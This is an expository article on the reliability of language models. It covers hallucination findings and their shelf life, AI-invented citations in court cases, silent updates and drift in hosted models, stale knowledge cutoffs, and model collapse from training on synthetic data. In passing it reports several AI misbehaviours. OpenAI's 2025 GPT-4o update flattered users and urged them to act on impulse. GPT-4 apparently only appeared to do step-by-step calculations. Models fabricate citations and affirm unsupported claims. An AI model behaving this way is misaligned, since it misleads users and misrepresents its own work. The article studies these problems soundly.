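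An experiment by Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, illustrates both cases. They took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether the research supported each one. For some hypotheses, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. The entropy of those answers is 1 bit, the maximum for two options, so repeating the question would expose the inconsistency. But in 2025, with GPT-5 mini, ChatGPT correctly identified only 16.4 per cent of the unsupported hypotheses, because it tended to affirm whatever it was given. If it affirmed an unsupported hypothesis all ten times, the entropy would be zero and repeating the question would not expose the error.

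Catching consistent errors requires information from outside the answers, such as the internal signals that probes read or an independent source. HalluHard's judge uses independent sources. The two students who checked its work needed about ten hours for ten responses because they had to understand the papers first. An automated judge is much faster but less reliable at deciding whether a source supports a claim, which is also the question that search leaves open.

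### Which published faults have faded

Since models change quickly, a rate published for one generation may not apply to the next. Queen and Zou (2026) tested this in *The shelf life of LLM findings* by repeating 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across release dates and compared the trend's value in September 2026 with the original effect. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

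By this measure, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger. The three stronger findings were that models acting as judges prefer their own writing, that models' praise follows the user's preferences, and that models asked for random numbers generate them unevenly.

Older findings about how often models invent references are out of date. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55 per cent of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely made up citations, although some models still do. The improvement seems fairly recent. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) reports that models with web access still invented citations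 when a group of economists asked them a standard set of economics questions in spring 2025.

"Expired" is a lenient label. If 55 per cent of citations were fake at first, the fitted trend could reach the threshold, a fifth of that rate, with 11 per cent still fake. A finding can also expire while remaining strong in individual models. Hallucinations in specialised fields and invented names of software packages have weakened but not expired. This is consistent with HalluHard's results on obscure works, and with the theory that facts rare in the training data are the hardest to get right.

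The retest appeared as a web page without peer review, as UA.News notes in *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, its summary of coverage by the journal *Nature*. Turner (2026) responds to this kind of concern in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, arguing that months of review would probably have made the results stale. The experiments also reuse old prompts, which is a more serious limitation. Developers may have trained their models to handle well-known failures, so a model that passes the original test could still fail a new one.

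### Invented citations in use

Fabricated citations have become more common even as the newest models produce fewer of them. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $110,000 for filings that contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. Voss also reports that Deloitte Australia refunded part of the price of a government report, which was about AU$440,000, after readers found invented references in it. Because Voss's article appears to contain an error about Gemini 4 Carbon, its count of court cases is best treated as approximate.

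Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told *Nature* that fabricated references in scientific papers have also increased since 2023. According to UA.News, he thinks the probable cause is wider use of language models, including older ones. The number of fakes depends on how much people use the models as well as on the error rate, so it would double if the rate fell to a tenth while use grew twentyfold. Counts of court cases leave out fakes that nobody noticed, so they also depend on how often judges and opposing lawyers check citations.

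## How a hosted model changes under an unchanged name

A hallucination rate measured in March may no longer hold in June, even if the service keeps the same name. Most people use language models that run on a provider's computers, which they reach through a chatbot or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests. The provider can change the service at any time, and customers see only the answers. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects users without a corresponding public disclosure.

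### What can change behind a name

The provider can replace the weights behind a model's name. Many product names are aliases that point to different snapshots over time. DeepSeek has offered the identifier "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten releases behind it in nineteen months, all listed in DeepSeek's release notes. A program that kept requesting "deepseek-chat" received a different model without any change to its own code.

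The provider can also quantize the model, which means rounding each weight to fewer bits. This saves memory but can change the model's answers. Together AI and Groq both host gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Together AI discloses the number format it uses and Groq does not, so customers cannot tell whether the two services run identical weights.

Other parts of the system can change while the weights stay exactly as they were:

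- **System prompt:** instructions that the provider places before the user's message, for example to keep answers short.
- **Filters:** separate classifiers that block some requests and answers. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not have this filter.
- **Routing:** software that decides which model or server handles a request.
- **Retrieval and tools:** the documents and programs available to the model. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that updating a document collection can change the answers of a product whose code has not changed.
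- **Reasoning budget:** how much the model may write to itself before it answers.
- **Serving software:** the code that runs the model on the provider's chips and picks each token from the probabilities.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. Chen, Zaharia and Zou first asked the models whether each of 500 numbers, such as 17077, was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 was right 97.6 per cent of the time in March and 2.4 per cent in June. Many users already suspected OpenAI of degrading GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied, and the result seemed to prove them right.

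Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would therefore score 100 per cent and one that always answers "composite" would score 0, even if neither can tell the two apart. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction.

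In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own. The table shows the percentage of right answers, calculated from their breakdown of the results.

| Version | Primes | Composites | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6 | 70.4 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4 | 99.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8 | 84.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8 | 65.6 | 76.2 |

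The June version of GPT-4 labelled nearly every number composite, and it scored about 50 per cent because half of them were. The two teams chose their composites differently, which may explain why the March version's 70.4 per cent on composites seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are divisible by 2 or 5 and can be recognised from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded numbers with a factor below 30. The March version may therefore have recognised the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest.

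The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's replies averaged 638 characters in March and 4 in June, when it usually gave only the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the March version only appeared to do the calculation, because it listed the possible divisors and then, without dividing, stated that none of them worked. Chen and colleagues checked its replies for eight numbers by hand and judged the logic mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. Their check doesn't settle whether the model did the calculation, since a model that guesses "prime" after listing divisors would also be right whenever the number is prime.

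Guessing works less well on another task from the same study, which asks how many "happy" numbers lie in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. When the prompt asked for step-by-step work, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 per cent in March to 35.2 per cent in June. Without that instruction, it scored 27.0 per cent in March and 32.0 per cent in June. The two versions were about equally good at answering directly, but accuracy fell with the step-by-step prompt because the June version no longer wrote out the steps when asked.

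This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability, what a model can do under some prompt, and behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Capabilities come from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while developers regularly change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it. The results do not prove that GPT-4 kept its ability, because nobody got the June version to write out the steps and then checked its accuracy. Fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities.

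The result for programming depended on formatting. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that automatically tests code, and asked for code without any other text. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which chatbots use to display code but Python cannot run. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52 per cent in March to 70 per cent in June. GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code. Software that ran its answers directly would have mostly stopped working, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes can harm users as much as a lost capability.

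### Providers' accounts of what went wrong

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please the user is called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes it to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, but calls this an early assessment.

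The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI admits that it did not proactively announce the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information.

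Faults in the software around the model can also make a service worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, a **routing error** sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased this share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

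A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third was a **compiler bug** in the step that selects the next token. Claude's probabilities are spread over several chips, and the serving software used a fast, approximate method to find the highest ones. Any mistakes were supposed to affect only very unlikely tokens. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A model that gave "Seattle" a high probability could then have named another city. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid this bug. Engineers exposed the bug in late August when they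 removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell their reports from the usual complaints. Its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing error began, the company announced on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) that it had identified the causes. It also says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

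Anthropic published a similar account in April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the company's products, none of which affected the API. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, then reversed this on 7 April after users objected. A message in the product had explained the reduction.

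The other two had effects that Anthropic did not foresee. On 26 March, it began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. The deletion was meant to happen once but recurred at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps. On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm, but a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop in scores on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

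Outsiders cannot check these accounts, and companies are most likely to publish them when many users have complained. The accounts show that such changes happen, but not how often.

### Detecting a change from outside

A customer can look for changes by asking a service the same questions at intervals, but comparing average scores is not enough. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an update then turns 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, the average score stays at 80%.

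| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 760 | 40 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 160 |

Accuracy is 80 per cent both times, yet 80 of the 1,000 answers, or 8 per cent, have changed. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic that captures this:

D = Pr[g(x) before ≠ g(x) after]

Here x is a request drawn from normal use, and g(x) is the outcome the system gives it. In practice, D is the share of a fixed question set on which the two outcomes differ. Abbas and colleagues apply it to outcomes such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person, but it works equally well for final answers. A high value does not necessarily mean that the system has become worse, since an update can also correct mistakes, but someone should inspect the requests whose outcomes differ.

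D also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the happy-number task rose by 17.6 percentage points between March and June 2023, but Chen and colleagues found that 77.2 per cent of its answers had changed.

Some answers change even when the model does not, because the serving software usually picks tokens with some randomness. The customer therefore needs a baseline, which is the share of answers that differ when the same version runs twice. On a survey of opinions, Chen and colleagues found that 27 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions, compared with 2.8 per cent between two runs of the March version and 7.0 per cent between two runs of the June version. The difference between versions was much too large for randomness to explain.

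Suppose the rate in the example above rises from a baseline of 3 per cent to 8 per cent. With 1,000 questions, that rise is nearly five times the standard error of the difference, if the two comparisons are treated as independent samples, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 questions, it is about one and a half standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

Faults that affect few requests are harder to find. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8 per cent of requests, so it would have affected about eight of 1,000 test questions. Even if it had changed all eight answers, the customer could not have distinguished them from the 30 that would differ anyway.

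A two-sample test compares two collections of outputs and can be used without knowing which answers are right. Suppose a customer sends one prompt 100 times before a suspected update and 100 times after it, and the answer begins with "Yes" 60 times before and 40 times after. The customer pools the 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100, and repeats this thousands of times. If the model has not changed, the before-and-after split is equivalent to a random one. Fewer than one in a hundred random splits produce a difference of 20 or more, so the model's behaviour has probably changed. The same procedure works for length, formatting or any other measurable property of the text. It does not show whether the answers have improved, or whether the provider changed the weights, the system prompt or something else.

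Customers also have to decide which changes matter to them. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends grouping test questions by the harm a failure would cause and setting a separate standard for each group. A company that uses a model to write software might require 95 per cent of its database code to pass, all structured output to have the correct format, and no code to fail a security check. It would then notice a formatting failure that breaks the product even if the model's average score had improved.

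In a test of 25 prompts on seven Claude models, database and login code stayed fairly stable, while structured output changed more. Most comparisons were between models with different names, so they don't show silent updates. One database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed one the next. The researchers take this as a sign of a silent change, but a single failure could also be chance, and they ran each prompt only three to five times.

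### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined how much outsiders can learn about such changes from public information. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs and safety evaluations, worth up to 37 points. The nine providers they assessed averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4 per cent. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere had 22 points, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

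| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned identifiers | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Documentation of how to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A published map from aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to verify that the evaluated model is the one served | 0 |

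Eight of the nine providers publish a change log, but the logs cover new models and prices more reliably than changes to existing models. None of the seven providers with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

Published evaluations do not always identify which version of a model was tested. OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots of GPT-5, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but its safety report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which snapshot produced them. Anthropic comes closest to solving this problem. According to its report on Claude Opus 4.7, it evaluated the final released snapshot, although some of the figures are the highest from several internal versions. Even then, customers have to trust the version name that the API returns, because they cannot inspect the weights, system prompt or filters behind it.

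Independent testing could fill some of this gap, but six providers' terms of service restrict it or could be read as restricting it. Cohere, one of the top scorers, explicitly forbids using its service for benchmarking.

The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score is not evidence that a provider changes its models secretly. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but nobody independently rescored the providers. The paper is inconsistent about how many providers document changes in the behaviour of existing models, giving both three and four. The study used only public evidence, and access to Meta's API was restricted for part of it, so some zeros may reflect what the researchers could not see.

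Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log every change to components such as system prompts, filters and routing, and repeat safety evaluations when a change affects capabilities or refusals by more than a set amount. Such a log would have included Anthropic's word limits of April 2026, but the compiler bug's effects only after someone noticed them.

### What pinning a version fixes

Pinning means requesting one dated snapshot instead of an alias. It protects a customer from an alias that starts pointing to a new model, as "deepseek-chat" did, and lets the customer test the new model before switching. A program pinned to GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot would not have received the formatting marks that appeared in June.

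The system around a model can change even when the user pins the model version. In August 2025, a request for a dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4 could have reached the wrong server. In Claude Code, the model could stay the same while Anthropic changed the system prompt and the reasoning effort. Settings that reduce randomness, such as a temperature of zero or a fixed seed, make answers more repeatable only while the provider keeps serving the same system.

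Replicate, another hosting company, goes further by identifying each deployment with a content hash, a code calculated from the files that changes if the files change. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest safeguard they found and evidence that fixed versions are technically feasible. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies.

Snapshots also expire. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept them for only a few months, which made research on its models hard to reproduce. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Customers who need a system to stay the same for longer can run a model with published weights on their own computers and keep the software fixed too. The model's knowledge cutoff also stays fixed, so its answers become more outdated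 over time.

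## How ageing and machine-written data degrade a model

A model that stays fixed goes out of date, but the newer text used to train a replacement includes some written by language models. Training on too much machine-written text can make the new model's output less varied and less accurate than the old model's.

### Fixed weights in a changing world

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured how age affects models of news and scientific papers. It compared models trained only on text from before the test period with models whose training text included that period. The models without recent text were worse at predicting the test documents, and the gap grew as the documents became newer. Making the models larger did not solve the problem. *Time Waits for No One!* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2022) found similar declines in performance on eight tasks involving social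 media, science, news and reviews. Further pretraining on recent text helped a little, but fine-tuning on recent task examples helped much more.

Developers now publish a knowledge cutoff for most models, but a model is usually not up to date even as of that day, because old text outnumbers new. For example, a corpus might contain 900 passages that name one prime minister and 100 that name the successor, who took office shortly before the cutoff. If nothing else in the passages tells them apart, the model minimises its training penalty by giving the former prime minister a probability of 90 per cent. A date in the question can shift the answer towards the right name, but many questions contain no date.

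Sometimes a model answers with a fact from newer text when the question asks for an older one. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking which year the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled for as of 2019. The right answer is 2020, but a model may answer 2021, the year the organisers later postponed them to.

### Measuring the effective cutoff

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches the model. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted the first 512 tokens of each version. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average penalty in bits. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight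 equally likely tokens. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity.

For Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, the lowest point was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that their training corpus included three times. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet the model matched versions from 2019 best. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own website, but the model still had an effective cutoff of about January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

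Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data and found two causes. New releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contain a good deal of old text. The software that removes duplicates from training data also misses copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can remain alongside the latest one.

These causes explain why the cutoff varies by subject. A Wikipedia article on a football club has many versions, while a newspaper report usually has one. When the researchers tested models on *New York Times* articles grouped by month of publication, perplexity began to rise with articles from early 2020, when the models' web data ended. The method shows which version of a text a model predicts best, which is only indirect evidence of how it would answer a question.

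Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested models' answers directly. They had DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions from news reports and checked them by hand. They kept 1,713 questions about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 also scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. The researchers then used an algorithm to look for dates at which the average score changed abruptly.

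| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Dates of abrupt drops | Average score before first drop | Refusals after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |

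The reliable knowledge of gpt-oss-120b ended ten months before its stated cutoff. After that point the model still attempted about two thirds of the questions, with an average score of 0.19, so most of those answers must have been wrong. Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two drops in Claude Sonnet 4 may reflect separate stages of training, with much less data added after early 2023, but their figures do not establish this. Between the drops, Claude's average score was 0.93 and it refused 46.8 per cent of questions, compared with 28.7 per cent before. If each refusal scored 0, the questions it did answer averaged about 1.75 in both periods, so its answers were no less accurate. The extra refusals could mean that Claude had stored fewer events from those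 years, or only that it was more cautious about them.

The date of the first drop is also suspicious. Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and two Mistral models all drop in the week of 26 February 2023, and Claude drops one week earlier. Four developers are unlikely to have ended a training stage at almost the same time. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text available to everyone, seems a more likely cause.

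Some uses of a model require certainty about its training cutoff. For example, a researcher testing a trading strategy on past prices needs a model whose training data does not include what happened next. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) includes three families of models built for this purpose, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT-Instruct and DatedGPT, which their developers trained only on text available before fixed dates.

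### Full Fact's test of five chatbots

Commercial chatbots can search the web, so their answers can include information from after their training cutoff. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods associated with the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

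The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber identifies the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and reports several of the errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. When asked about support for asylum seekers, several chatbots mentioned a weekly payment of £8.86, which the government had raised to £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the old figure as the answer.

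Other answers changed from day to day. Full Fact asked chatbots when England last won a major football trophy. On some days, several correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On other days, they answered 2022, the year of the team's previous European title. Randomness, different search results or a change by the provider could each explain this, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which did.

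Some errors occurred even with recent sources. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the year's total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result also included arrivals on 1 August.

With only 22 questions, the test is too small to show how often chatbots give outdated answers in general, but it does show that the problem persisted after an earlier warning. That warning came from a study by 22 media organisations, in which the German broadcaster DW found that an AI assistant named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office, and that another answer named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him.

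### Why search only partly solves the problem

A chatbot that can search the web may still give an outdated answer if nothing in the question suggests that the answer has changed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, without search, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older and less protective American standards. It did not mention that its information might be out of date, or that the European Union had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024, after the model's likely cutoff. Because the question mentions no date or news event, a model with a search tool might also answer it from memory.

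When a chatbot does search, it may find an outdated source. In September 2026, Stirling Council's website still gave the asylum payment as £8.86, fifteen months after the increase. Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* reports that the page was marked as updated on 11 September 2026. A search system that preferred recent, official pages would have ranked it highly. Full Fact does not claim that any chatbot used the page, and the council corrected the figure when the charity contacted it.

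The best source may also be in another language. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day reports from six regional BBC services over 14 days in February 2026. Only one of the services publishes in English, but according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first. An English page may give a different figure from the local report.

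There may be no reliable source on a new rumour until someone writes one. In an earlier trial of chatbots' answers about false claims circulating online, Full Fact identified 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others continued to give the wrong one.

Retrieval also leaves the old information in the weights, where it can affect answers that nobody thinks to check. For example, models learn from programs written for old versions of software libraries. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 37.4 per cent of the library calls GPT-3.5 generated were deprecated, meaning the library's developers had marked them for replacement.

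### Training on the output of other models

The lasting remedy for an outdated model is to train a new one on recent text, but the web now contains a great deal of text written by earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied what happens when each model is trained on the previous one's output. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages from them. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-125m on those continuations, used that copy's output to train the next, and so on.

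Later generations produced more and more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with errors that the first model would never have made. In the paper's best-known example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

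Training on machine-written data can cause model collapse. In the early stage, the model loses rare content, and an average score may not show the loss. In the late stage, its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

A normal distribution, the bell curve that describes quantities such as height, shows why this happens. Draw n values from a distribution with variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n values from the new one, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, the value that makes the sample most probable, is

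σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the sample. This estimate is too low on average, because x̄ comes from the same values and therefore lies closer to them than the true mean does. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n)σ², so after g generations the expected variance is

(1 − 1/n)^g · σ²

With 100 values per generation, the average variance falls by 1 per cent each generation, so about 37 per cent remains after 100 generations. The median is lower, at about 13 per cent, because a few runs with unusually large variances raise the average.

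Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the variance estimate, but it doesn't prevent collapse. The expected variance then stays constant, while the variance in a typical run still shrinks because random errors multiply. For example, a 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent fall leaves 99 per cent of the original. After 100 generations, the median variance is about 36 per cent of the original. The distribution's centre also moves. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, it typically ends up about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started, and later generations have no data to bring it back.

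Larger samples slow this process. With 10,000 values per generation, about 99 per cent of the expected variance remains after 100 generations. But even a large sample contains few examples of a rare fact. If a fact appears in one passage in 1,000, a set of 1,000 generated passages has a 37 per cent chance of omitting it, even when the model reproduces all frequencies perfectly. A model trained only on a set that omits the fact cannot learn it, and neither can its successors. Facts that appear only once in the training data, which are a source of hallucination according to Kalai and colleagues' theorem, would therefore be among the first to disappear.

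### Does keeping real data prevent collapse?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that nobody deletes the existing web each time a new model appears. They compared two procedures. In one, each generation's output replaces the previous data, as in the bell curve example. In the other, new output is added to the original data and all earlier output.

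They prove the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Each new batch of data adds a random error with some variance v. When batches replace each other, the errors add up, and after g generations the variance of the total error is g · v. When batches accumulate, the newest one makes up only 1/g of the data and shifts the fit by only 1/g of its error. The total is then

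v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²) < (π²/6) · v ≈ 1.64v

After 100 generations, the error variance is 100 times v if new data replace the old, and about 1.6 times v if the data accumulate. The same reasoning applies to the bell curve. If someone keeps the original 100 values and adds 100 generated ones each time, the expected variance never falls below about 98 per cent of its starting value.

The researchers found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories and in models that generate images or the shapes of molecules. Replacing the data made the models steadily worse, while accumulating it kept their performance roughly stable.

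One objection to accumulating data is that each generation must train on more data than the last, while computing budgets are limited. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested a compromise in which the data accumulate but each model trains on a fixed-size sample of them. Performance declined slowly, without the rapid collapse seen when new data replaced the old.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, question whether a bounded error is good enough, since developers who collect more data expect the error to keep falling. They found that in a regression model, even 1 per cent of synthetic data can stop the error from continuing to fall. For example, if the true value of a quantity is 10 and 1 per cent of the data come from a model that puts it at 11, the average approaches 10.01, because collecting more data in the same proportions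 removes random error but not this bias.

These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Errors can stay bounded, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues show, and still stop shrinking, as Dohmatob and colleagues show. The remaining error in the example is also small, so the practical effect depends on how wrong the synthetic data are and how much of the corpus they make up. Neither result describes the web exactly, because people there also add new writing and choose which machine-written text to publish.

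### Filtered synthetic data in practice

Developers also generate training data on purpose, and they usually select or check it. Selection can add information that the generating model lacked. If a model writes 100 programs and 20 pass a test, those 20 are better training data than the model's average output. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, tested selection on two tasks, a mathematical calculation and news summarisation, where training on unfiltered output caused collapse. Selecting the better outputs prevented the collapse, even when the checker made mistakes.

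A filter that keeps only typical outputs can speed up collapse. For example, keeping only the values within one standard deviation of the mean of a bell curve reduces the variance by 71 per cent in a single generation. A grader that scores conventional prose higher could have a similar effect on text, and the loss of variety would be hard to notice because each remaining passage would look good.

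*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest comparison of synthetic and natural text for pretraining, with more than 1,000 models trained. Some of the synthetic text was web pages rephrased by a model, and some was textbook-style passages that a model wrote without a source page. When the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same validation loss (the average penalty on text held out from training) five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than natural text. Textbook-style text alone gave clearly worse results in many subjects, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. The experiment covered one round of generation, so it can't show what would happen after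 many.

Rephrasing training text can also help a model store facts. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that an early version of its model answered 23.8 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly after training on the same Wikipedia text ten times. After training once on each of ten different rephrasings, it answered 28.9 per cent correctly. The company used an automated check that each rephrasing kept the original meaning. The result agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which models learned facts from many differently worded repetitions.

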